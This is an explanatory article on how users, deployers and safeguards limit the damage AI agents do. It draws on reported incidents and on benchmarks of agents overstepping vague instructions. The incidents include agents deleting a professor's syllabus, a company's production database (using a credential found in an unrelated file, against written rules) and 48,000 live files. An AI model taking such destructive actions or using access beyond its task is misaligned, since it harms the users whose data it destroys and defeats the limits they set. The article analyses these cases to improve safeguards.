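# User Competence in the Safe Deployment of AI Agents

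## What users contribute to an agent's safety

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's mistake can do damage, such as deleting a file, before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent's safety therefore depends partly on how clearly the user states the task, what they allow the agent to do, and whether they check the results. User competence means doing these jobs well enough to keep an agent's mistakes from causing damage. Psychologists and engineers studied similar jobs in aircraft and process plants for decades before language models existed, and research on AI users borrows much of its vocabulary from that work.

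In November 2026 William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, the agent, in the words of his post on X, "deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus". PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), a report in a Polish computer magazine, reproduces the post. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that when someone online asked Baude for his exact instructions, he replied that he had asked only for updated page numbers in old class notes.

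Baude also posted a screenshot of the agent's message, which listed the lost files as the final syllabus for the autumn 2026 term and the 2023 class notes from the top level of the folder. The agent had found one wrong page reference, involving pages 484 and 485 according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), but had not made the edits. It asked whether Baude would restore the files through Dropbox, the cloud storage service, or wanted the agent to try. In PC Format's Polish version of the message, the files could not be restored. Sina and Al Watan report only that nobody had restored them yet, which fits the later recovery. Baude got everything back through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported on 6 November, and told the story as a public service announcement.

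Nobody has published the cause of the deletion. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that the model version and the interface are unknown, and that the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than Baude intended. The agent's explanation, which Tom's Hardware put in its headline ("I deleted your files through my own carelessness"), does not establish the cause, because a model composes such an apology after the event and it is no substitute for a log of the commands. The case illustrates, on a small scale, the user's place in the process, but it cannot show how often agents delete files like this or which safeguard failed.

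### Model, harness, tools and permissions

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in and produces text, and has no access to a disk. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context (the user's instruction, standing rules, the contents of files already read), runs the model's tool calls and controls when to ask the user. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names an operation and its target, such as listing the files in a folder.

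A job like Baude's typically runs as a loop. The harness passes the instruction to the model, and the model replies with a call to list the folder. The harness runs that call and adds the file names to the context. The model then calls for one of the files, receives its text, calls for an edit, receives the result, and continues this way until it produces a final message with no call. One sentence from the user can set off dozens of steps that the user didn't write.

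Deleting a file is another call of the same kind. An agent may do it for ordinary reasons, such as clearing away working copies, and will lose the originals if it mistakes them for copies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another case, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. It is unknown whether Baude's agent made a similar mistake.

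Permissions determine which calls the harness will run. Access limits set which files the agent can reach, such as one folder or the whole disk, and whether it can write to them or only read them. Approval rules set which of the actions within those limits need a person's consent. For those actions, the harness shows a permission prompt, which halts the agent until the user allows or refuses the action. Under auto-approve, the harness shows no prompt. Sina gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers, where the owner's authorisation settings determine whether it may read files, change documents or execute system commands. In Baude's case, the deletion ran while he was at lunch, so no rule in force made it wait for his approval. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he had chosen to let such actions run without a prompt, had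 approved something broad beforehand, or had never seen the option.

Three parties influence such settings. The *user* gives the agent its task and receives the result. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to use and decides who may use it and with what access. The *developer* builds the model or the agent product, and so chooses the defaults, which most people never change. Baude was the user and Anthropic the developer. If he set the agent up himself, he also made the choices that a deployer would make in a company, perhaps without thinking of them as a separate job. A clerk in a bank makes none of those choices and may be unable to see them. So when someone says the user should have been more careful, the precautions in question, such as a backup, a narrower folder or a prompt before deletion, may have been up to the deployer or developer.

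### What the user has to be able to do

*Specifying the task* means stating the goal, the target, the context and the limits so that the intended reading is plain. An instruction that leaves any of these open is underspecified. Baude's request has two readings, though it looks simple. It could mean renumbering the pages of the notes, which is how Cross and the headline in Tom's Hardware describe the job. It could also mean correcting the notes' references to pages in another text, such as a casebook whose page numbers changed in a new edition. The only error the agent reported, a wrong reference around page 484, fits the second reading much better. The request, at least as Baude summarised it, also leaves open whether to overwrite the old files or save new ones.

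No reading of Baude's request includes deleting a syllabus, though. The deletion was an overstep, meaning an action on the wrong object, or one wider or more destructive than the task required. Better wording about page numbers would not obviously have prevented it. Baude could have added a constraint, a limit on what the agent may do during the task, such as an order to delete nothing. That might have helped, but it would not have guaranteed that the syllabus was safe. Cross describes an unverified case from September 2026 in which a developer ordered an agent to modify only a copy and still lost the originals.

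*Checking the output* means comparing what the agent did with what the task required. For Baude this took no skill, because the agent's message listed the missing files. If it had mentioned only the page reference, he would probably have noticed within days that the syllabus was gone, since he was teaching from it that term. But he might not have noticed that the 2023 notes were missing until he next wanted them, and by then the storage service might no longer have had the deleted copies. An error that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided is a silent defect. A user who inspects only what they asked for will not find one elsewhere in the folder.

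The remaining skill is *noticing a misunderstanding* while the work is still under way. Signs include a plan that mentions files the user never had in mind, a question that makes no sense for the task, or a long run of commands for a short job. A user who notices one of these can stop a destructive action even after giving a poor instruction, but only if they are present or the harness waits for them. This skill also requires a different kind of knowledge from the other two, because expertise in the subject of the work is not enough. A constitutional lawyer who can judge a page citation at a glance still needs to understand file systems to tell whether a command will remove three temporary files or the whole folder.

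### Overtrust, overreliance and automation bias

When users fail at these jobs, observers tend to blame too much trust in the machine, and so conflate a belief, an act and a habit. *Overtrust* is the belief that the system is more reliable than it is. *Overreliance* is the act of accepting a wrong output or action, whatever the person believes. *Automation bias* is the habit of following an automated system instead of checking for oneself, and is one of several causes of overreliance.

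In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) strictly use the behavioural definition of overreliance, and they include giving a system a job it should not have had. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code containing a security hole, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Trust makes such acts more likely, but the two are only loosely linked, because people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their workload or find out what it can do.

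Overreliance can occur without overtrust. An office manager who thinks an agent is mediocre may still approve its errors because there are forty invoices to clear by five o'clock. A colleague who overtrusts the agent, believing it infallible, may come to no harm for months because its work happens to be right. The two problems need different remedies, since a warning that agents make mistakes can correct the colleague's belief but won't give the manager more time. Automation bias is harder to see from outside because a person who checks the system's correct answer and agrees looks the same as one who agrees without checking. They can be distinguished only when the system is wrong.

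Baude's going to lunch is weak evidence of any of this. He may have thought the agent could not fail, but he may just as well have judged that a dull job on backed-up files was worth the risk. That judgment would have been defensible, since he lost no files in the end.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to count real-world cases of overreliance. They had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and kept the cases on which all three agreed. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reports. The label covered any case where people relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", a description that is easy to apply to almost anyone after an accident. The count is decent evidence that overreliance regularly appears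 among reported failures, but poor evidence of how often a given user overrelies, because the database doesn't record the times when someone checked and caught the error.

### The person left in charge of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is hard even for trained people. Writing mainly about process plants, she observed that designers automate what they can, often because they consider the operator unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. In practice, this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

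Operators do badly both at taking over from an automated system and at monitoring it, for reasons that have little to do with effort. Skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again at the controls, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. On monitoring, Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She added that if a computer has the job because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions step by step and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

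An agent divides the work in much the same way. It makes the routine edits and leaves the user with ambiguous questions, odd commands and errors that look like good work. The user also stops practising on the routine cases that would have taught them to recognise those errors. But Bainbridge's operators had training and watched one plant for years, while many agent users have had no training and change tasks several times a day. Her half-hour figure therefore should not be applied to people reading an agent's messages. Her argument about what is left for the human still applies well, because it depends only on how designers divide the labour.

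In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the standard terms for failures in the use of automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, not malicious use, and it leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Ibrahim and colleagues treat the two as opposite failures and list further causes of disuse, such as distrust after past errors and people's overestimates of their own ability. The same user can do both at once. For example, someone who switches off permission prompts because nearly all of them halted harmless actions has abandoned a useful warning and now relies more on the agent. *Abuse* is a failure by designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people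 who remain responsible for it.

### The user as a safety component

If a deployment is safe only when the user catches the agent's mistakes, then the user is one of its safety components. Like a smoke alarm, the user fails at some rate that varies with conditions, and a deployer can estimate that rate by testing.

Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the agent oversteps, and let *d* be the user's detection rate, meaning here the share of those oversteps that the user notices in time to stop the damage. The share of tasks that end in damage is then *q* × (1 − *d*). In a hypothetical example, an agent oversteps once in 500 tasks and the user stops 80 percent of the oversteps, so one task in 2,500 ends in damage. At 50 tasks a day, that is about one damaging task every 50 working days, compared with one every ten days if no user were watching.

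Now suppose the developer improves the agent so that it oversteps once in 2,000 tasks. The user sees far fewer errors, gets out of practice, and stops only 20 percent of them. Damage then follows in one task out of 2,500, the same rate as before. The two effects may not cancel exactly, and a large enough improvement in the agent would outweigh any decline in the user. But a deployer who assumes that *d* stays at 80 percent while the agent improves ignores the effect that Bainbridge described.

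A user's detection rate depends on the situation as well as the person. Ibrahim and colleagues list factors that research has found to affect reliance: time and mental capacity, expertise in the task, a disposition to trust, enjoyment of effortful thinking, and interface features such as signs of uncertainty or deliberate friction. When a task demands more than people can process, they may accept the output without properly verifying it. The rate also depends on whether the user is present. Whatever Baude's detection rate was at his desk, it was zero while he was at lunch, but the Dropbox copies did not depend on where he was.

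A deployer can measure a user's detection rate with a seeded test, which involves planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the user finds. Asking users whether they check carefully measures only their opinion of themselves. The formula requires the detection rate for errors the agent actually makes, which may be lower than the test result because the same things can mislead both user and agent, such as two files with nearly the same name. A user who finds nine out of ten planted spelling mistakes may find far fewer of the oversteps that come from a confusion the user shares with the agent.

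## Deciding which safeguards may depend on the user

No user catches every error, and for some actions even the most skilled user catches almost none. The deployer therefore has to decide, before anyone starts work with an agent, which errors to leave to the user and which to prevent or repair by other means. The deployer can list the actions the agent can take, sort them by how easily they can be undone and how much one mistake can affect, and ask whether the user could notice an error in each action in time to stop it. If not, the deployer needs a limit that works even when the user does nothing.

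### Listing and sorting the agent's actions

The list should cover everything the agent can do, which is usually much more than its task requires. If the agent has only a few narrow tools, such as one that searches invoices and one that drafts emails, the list consists of those tools. An agent that can run commands can do anything its account on the computer allows, and can use any password or key in a file it can read. For such an agent, the deployer has to start from the account's access rights and search the files it can read for passwords and keys.

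*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) provides a scale of twelve classes of action, from reading records to creating further agents. It classes drafting a memo as fully reversible, closing a case as semi-reversible, and notifying a customer as hard to reverse. Each agent's profile lists its permitted and prohibited actions. Combinations of permissions also need checking, because an agent that may read payroll files and send email can disclose everyone's salary, though neither permission looks alarming alone.

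Whether a command can be undone may depend on where it runs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agent actions into five classes from R0 to R4, therefore treats reversibility as a "declared recovery contract", a claim that the deployment has to fulfill. Its classifier doesn't make backups or run recoveries, so a deployer who wants to mark file deletion as reversible should first have someone delete a file and restore it.

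Reach matters separately from reversibility, because an action that is easy to undo can still do harm in the meantime. A bank can lift a mistaken block on a card in a minute, but by then the customer may have been stranded at a petrol station. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for how far to automate an action, and includes severity among the other four. *Can You Undo It?* also treats severity and authorisation as separate tests.

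### Could the user see the error, in time, and stop it?

To *see* an error, the user needs a screen on which the wrong action looks different from the right one, and enough knowledge to spot the difference. Whether they can see it *in time* depends on the ratio of the time they have to the time a competent person needs for the review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses this ratio as a criterion, and rules out approval of individual actions when the review takes longer than the time available. To *stop* the action, the user needs a control that reaches everything carrying it out, including any script the model started that would keep running after the model is halted.

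The table applies these questions to an invented case, an agent that handles supplier invoices for an office manager.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Could the manager see an error, in time, and stop it? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment list | Yes, by discarding it | One document | Yes, nothing happens until she uses it | Her review |
| Email a supplier | No | Outside the firm | Yes, if the agent can only save drafts | She sends the message herself |
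| Delete invoice files | Only from a backup | The whole shared folder | No, a script finishes in seconds | A separate working copy, and a backup the agent cannot reach |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment | Not by reading, since a wrong digit looks like a right one | No write access for the agent |

If all three answers are yes, the manager is a possible safeguard. How good a safeguard she is depends on her detection rate, which the deployer still has to measure.

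The deployer can then turn the sorted list into settings. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The last group is the weak point, because people who get too many permission prompts start approving them by reflex.

Where the user cannot be the safeguard, the limit must hold even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions, so a rule in the prompt is not enough. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers agents that operate laboratory instruments, recommends treating the agent as a fallible operator and passing each action through controls independent of the model, because the model may misinterpret or misapply a written rule. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for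 organisations that deploy agents, likewise recommends enforcing important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible.

In an office, that usually means credentials that work for only one job, a separate copy of the files to work on, and a backup under an account whose password the agent cannot find. Each of these has drawbacks, and *AI-GRACE* requires teams to justify every added layer against the delay, expense and complexity it brings and the ways it can itself fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a deployer may reasonably accept more failures and fewer controls where the possible harm is minor.

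### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational safety has long had a rule for choosing between protecting people by design and relying on them to be careful. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the United States' research institute for workplace safety, ranks five kinds of measure by general effectiveness:

1. *Elimination* removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
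2. *Substitution* replaces the hazard with something safer.
3. *Engineering controls*, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from the worker.
4. *Administrative controls* change how people work, through training, job rotation and rest breaks.
5. *Personal protective equipment*, such as gloves and respirators, works only when people wear it correctly and consistently.

The top three controls rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction", whereas the other two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. NIOSH still recommends training people to use whatever controls an employer chooses, and it considers administrative measures useful until better ones are ready.

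For an agent, elimination means withholding an ability. Baude's syllabus would have been safe if his agent had lacked permission to delete anything. Substitution could mean moving files to a recycle folder instead of permanently deleting them. Restricted credentials and isolated copies are engineering controls, while user training and written instructions are administrative controls. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* quotes a Hacker News commenter who also classes rules in an agent's prompt as administrative. This seems right, since such a rule works only if the model follows it.

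The reasoning behind the ranking applies well to agents, because their users also get tired, busy and distracted. The categories are harder to apply. A deployer would do better to class a permission prompt with training and instructions than with engineering controls, even though it is part of the software. NIOSH's criteria for a good engineering control include minimal user action and no interference with the work, but a prompt requires a decision every time and interrupts the job.

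Unlike most workplace hazards, agents can also find a way around a barrier. An agent that fails with one tool may try another. That is why *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends that scripts go through the same controlled interface as the harness, and that any lock sit at the closest point shared by agents, people and automated scripts.

The largest difference is that files can be restored intact from a copy, whereas the hierarchy covers preventing exposure and has no level for reversing an injury. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accordingly separates prevention controls, which make failures rarer, from recovery controls, which limit their effects. For lost data, a good backup can be more effective than most preventive measures, but it doesn't help when a confidential document has been sent to the wrong person.

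### Calculating what each layer contributes

Backups add a factor to the earlier formula for damage, *q* × (1 − *d*). If backups repair a share *b* of the errors the user misses, the share of tasks that end in lasting loss is *q* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *b*).

In a hypothetical example, an agent errs in one task in 200, the user catches 40 percent of the errors in time, and backups undo 95 percent of the rest. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent makes 50 errors, the user misses 30 of them, and 1.5 become lasting losses.

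| Assumed change | Errors | Missed by the user | Lasting losses per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 1.5 |
| User detection rises from 40% to 60% | 50 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Backup success rises from 95% to 99% | 50 | 30 | 0.3 |

Raising user detection from 40 to 60 percent removes a third of the losses, while raising backup success from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths. Losses depend on the proportion of errors that each layer lets through, which falls from 60 to 40 percent for the user and from 5 to 1 percent for the backup. To match the better backup's 0.3 losses by improving the user alone, the deployer would have to raise detection to 88 percent.

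Backups are not always the better investment. They can't recall an email sent to the wrong customer, so for errors of that kind *b* is zero and all 30 missed errors remain. Restoring from a backup also takes time and may lose the work done since the last copy.

### When one cause defeats two safeguards

The multiplication is correct only if 95 percent is the backup's success rate *among the errors the user missed*. Deployers rarely have that figure. They are more likely to know how often restores work after a disk failure, which is a different kind of event.

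Suppose one error in ten destroys the backup along with the original. That is five errors per 10,000 tasks. The user misses three of them, and all three become lasting losses. The user also misses 27 of the other 45 errors, and backups fail to recover 5 percent of those, or 1.35. The total is 4.35 lasting losses, nearly three times the original estimate.

The ranking of the improvements also changes. Raising the success rate of the surviving backups to 99 percent now reduces losses only to 3.27, while raising user detection to 60 percent reduces them to 2.9. Moving the backup out of the agent's reach is better than either because it returns losses to the original 1.5.

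Time can link two safeguards in the same way. The errors a user misses tend to be inconspicuous, so they may stay hidden until the deployer has discarded the last good backup. If a third of the 30 missed errors last that long, those 10 cannot be undone, and 5 percent of the other 20 adds one more. The total of 11 is about seven times the first estimate. Keeping old copies for longer would reduce it, whereas a more reliable backup system would barely change it.

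The same problem arises when a second AI model does the checking, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore calls for measuring how independent the checking model is of the acting one, and gives its highest rating to checks that use no learned model.

### The PocketOS database

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. The count can't give an error rate because it includes only failures, but individual cases can show where a deployer's safeguards were missing.

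On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, the live data behind the booking software it makes for car-rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume with a single command, in nine seconds.

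Several safeguards failed together, starting with the written rules, which told the agent not to guess, and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

The limits on the token failed too. Crane said his team had created it to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. He blamed Railway for offering no narrower kind. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating one. *Empty Pockets*, a post on the software-mishap blog The Daily WTF, tested the process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token for changing production domains could therefore have deleted production data, so the reliable precaution was to keep it where the agent could not find it.

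Railway's own protection was also incomplete. Anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

Finally, the backups PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume. Crane concluded that Railway stored them in the same place, and his company had to work from a three-month-old copy for more than a day. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Neither the agent nor Crane could reach that offsite safeguard. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire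 database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

A more skilled user at the keyboard would probably not have prevented the deletion. The instructions already forbade it, and nine seconds is too short for anyone to notice and intervene. A permission prompt might have given someone the chance, but Crane does not say in his post whether he had set Cursor to auto-approve commands. The Daily WTF assumes that the team had switched such protections off, but the Cursor rule it cites concerns connected third-party tools, and the agent sent its command directly.

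A more skilled deployer could have prevented the deletion by storing the token securely, and could have shortened the disruption by keeping recent backups at a second provider. Crane was responsible for both. The sorting procedure would have helped him only if he had searched for stored tokens and checked what they could do, because deployers would not otherwise expect an agent working on a test system to be able to delete the production database.

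The details about the routine task, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token and the nine seconds come from Crane's account. Railway confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine, that the token had account-wide access and that the deletion was immediate. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, reports that Crane later showed its interviewer the rules file, the token's location and the session log. These materials are better evidence than his word alone, though he supplied them all. The agent's "confession" is no better evidence than the apology Baude received.

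### The 48,000 files

Far less is certain about the September 2026 case of the developer who told an agent to work only on copies. The only source is his own account, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the deletion as an allegation. Later articles based on TechRadar's add no independent evidence.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account. The developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy files from a program for analysing stock options, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly. The last one involved rebuilding a test area called the "mirror", which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to other folders. These junctions pointed to the developer's working files.

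When the agent cleared out the mirror, it followed the junctions and deleted what they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. TechRadar reports that this took 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on a French developers' site, attributes the error to a clean-up script the agent had written, which did not recognise the links.

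The separate copy failed as a safeguard because part of the mirror led back to the originals. The developer's instruction to spare the originals was clear, and the agent may have understood it correctly. A script aimed at the mirror looks consistent with that instruction unless one knows that the two are connected.

The developer also had Git, a system that records earlier versions of files, but the same deletion could reach its history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. In the calculation, *b* may have been very high for an ordinary mistake in one file, but it was close to zero for this error.

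Better wording would not have saved the files. A user who read the script before it ran and understood junctions could have stopped it, but few users know how junctions behave, and after ten successful jobs this user had little reason to look. Once the script was running, he had less than two minutes to stop it.

A different setup would have been more effective. If the agent had worked on a real copy, under an account that could not change the originals, the loss would have been prevented. Many Reddit commenters recommended regularly sending the files to a remote repository such as GitHub, which would have let him recover whatever he had already uploaded. That habit is much easier to teach than how Windows junctions behave, and it works whatever causes the deletion, provided the agent has no credentials that let it delete the remote copy too.

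## Writing an instruction the agent can follow safely

Access limits can keep an agent out of a folder, but they don't show which of two similar files inside the folder the user meant. Often only the user knows that, so the agent can't find out unless the user says which one.

### The parts of an instruction

An instruction to change something should cover five things:

1. The *action*, in a verb that rules out the alternatives. "Archive" and "delete" do this, whereas "sort out" does not.
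2. The *target*, identified by a full name, path or number that fits only one object or one set of objects.
3. The *end state*, meaning what will be true when the job is done, so that the agent knows when to stop.
4. The *inputs*, meaning the files, records or versions the agent should work from.
5. The *constraints*, meaning what the agent must leave alone even if touching it would help.

These parts resemble what people already put in their requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) took 380 prompts that developers gave to coding agents and sorted them by what the developer asked the agent to address, the context supplied, the constraints and the strategy.

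A part missing from an instruction matters only if the agent cannot fill it in from elsewhere. For this reason, *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of language, from underspecification, which also depends on context. "Delete the draft" is underspecified if the folder contains three drafts, but complete if it contains only one.

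She and colleagues also describe three ways in which an agent's action can differ from what the user wanted. The agent may choose the wrong tool, as when a user asks it to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him $30 instead. It may choose the right tool but fill in details that the request does not support. Or it may act on one reading of a vague request, as when a user asks it to "handle" some payment requests and it pays them. Better wording mainly prevents the last kind of error. The request to Daniel was already clear, so preventing that error requires a fix by the developer or a check before the payment.

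### When the target is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep when an honest instruction leaves something out. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, which appeared in July 2026, contains 69 families of tasks in releasing and running software, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

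The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each family, 2,208 in all, and kept the computer environment and the correct action the same throughout. They varied three things:

- *Intent clarity* has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, and the vaguer ones strip out context and add hints of a live system.
- *Target certainty* also has four levels, from a unique full name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
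- *Blast radius* has two levels. The instruction places the job either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

A program then compared the environment before and after each run. It recorded a *Safe Success* if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing more, and a *Wrong Target* if the agent acted on any other object. It recorded an *OverScope* if the agent did something broader or more destructive than the task required, even to the right object, such as forcing a deletion where an ordinary one would do. A run can be both a Wrong Target and an OverScope, and either counts as an overstep.

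The table gives the results for runs in which the agent acted, combining all the agents tested.

| What the researchers varied | Safe Success | Wrong Target | OverScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from unique name to vaguest phrase | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius, from contained to shared or live | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

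Agents often coped with a vague verb when only one object fitted the request. When the target was vague, they tended to pick a plausible object from what they found nearby and act on it. They acted a little less often with the vaguest target (59.5 percent of runs) than with the clearest (70.9 percent).

The agents were almost as willing to act on shared or live jobs (64.0 percent) as on contained ones (65.5 percent). A user who mentions that a system is live should therefore not expect the agent to take more care. Ji and colleagues tested only these two levels of blast radius, so this comparison is cruder than the others, but there was little difference in any of the five setups.

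Even when the instruction uniquely named the target, agents went over scope in nearly a third of the runs in which they acted. Some of those instructions were vague about the action, but the type of system also mattered. On jobs that change one self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file, agents went over scope in 14.4 to 37.6 percent of runs, depending on the area of work. The rate was 59.8 percent for deployment and traffic control and 77.2 percent for infrastructure and monitoring, although Ji and colleagues treat the infrastructure result as a trend rather than a precise estimate. In those areas, an agent often has to change one thing by editing a mechanism that controls many. To silence one alert, it might edit a rule that covers all of them.

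These percentages do not predict how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Only one of the 32 versions of each instruction was fully explicit, and the agents ran without permission prompts. The five setups combined three harnesses with three models. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and the size of the third, DeepSeek-v4, was not stated. The paper's headline figure is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, but they did so in only 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs.

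The comparison between clear and vague instructions is more useful than the totals because the researchers changed only the wording. A high completion rate can also mislead a deployer. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both Safe Success (36.8 percent of all its runs) and oversteps (46.3 percent) because it acted far more often than the other models.

### When the limits go unstated

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) varied constraints separately, which UnderSpecBench did not. Its 48 tasks range from scheduling a meeting across time zones to compiling sales figures and repairing software. Each task has seven versions. One gives full information, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (which includes the inputs and the target) or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of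 20,160 runs.

The researchers checked separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it stayed within the constraints. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both.

| Information given | Finished | Stayed within constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
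| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents left the job unfinished but stayed within the constraints in 80 percent of runs. Some of these agents had asked what the user wanted, but the researchers sent no replies, so those runs counted as unfinished. Poor context had a similar effect and also raised the cost. AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text, and agents used about 181,000 tokens when the context was ambiguous, compared with 107,000 when they had full information.

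When constraints were missing, by contrast, agents finished slightly more of the jobs than they did with full information, but none of those runs counted as a success. A user who looked only at the finished work would often have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

The zero measures the effect of leaving constraints out, not disobedience, because Huang and colleagues scored every version against the constraints in the full version, including those they had withheld from the agent. In the meeting task, for example, the full request forbade the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool's description included a warning that the packet exposed credentials and was not needed. The version with missing constraints omitted both the ban and the warning, so an agent that opened the packet broke a rule it had never seen.

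Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. In the same meeting task, the request with missing constraints included an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that appeared useful. People who forget a rule do not usually also invite the agent to break it. The ambiguous version is probably closer to an ordinary lapse, though it too presented the restricted material as relevant. It still banned clearly secret material but did not make clear what the ban covered, and success fell to 33.7 percent.

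When the request and the tool descriptions stated the limits plainly, agents nearly always kept to them (98.7 percent, top row), which is the most encouraging result for someone writing an instruction. Those limits mostly concerned which tools and data to use, so the figure is weaker evidence that agents will keep to a rule such as "change only the copies", which they can break by accident.

### Whether to start with the target or the constraints

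The two papers begin with different advice for users. Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact resource, which they consider the precaution that takes the least effort. Huang and colleagues recommend first stating which operations and data the agent may use, then the required result, and then the inputs.

Their advice differs because their tests involved different risks. A typical UnderSpecBench task is to make one change to one of several similar objects, so a wrong guess about the target does immediate damage. In AM-Bench, an agent with poor context might compile a report from the wrong sales data, which wastes time but usually breaks no rule. The violations there came largely from tools that gave access to protected material. A user who names the right sales file has still not said whether the agent may also open the credentials stored nearby.

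A user should specify the target first when the agent will delete, overwrite, send or pay for something and more than one object could fit the description. An exact target also partly constrains the agent, since "delete these three files" gives no permission to delete a fourth. The user should state constraints first when the agent can reach confidential material or take actions the task does not need. Constraints also matter more in long jobs, because each step gives the agent another chance to use something it shouldn't.

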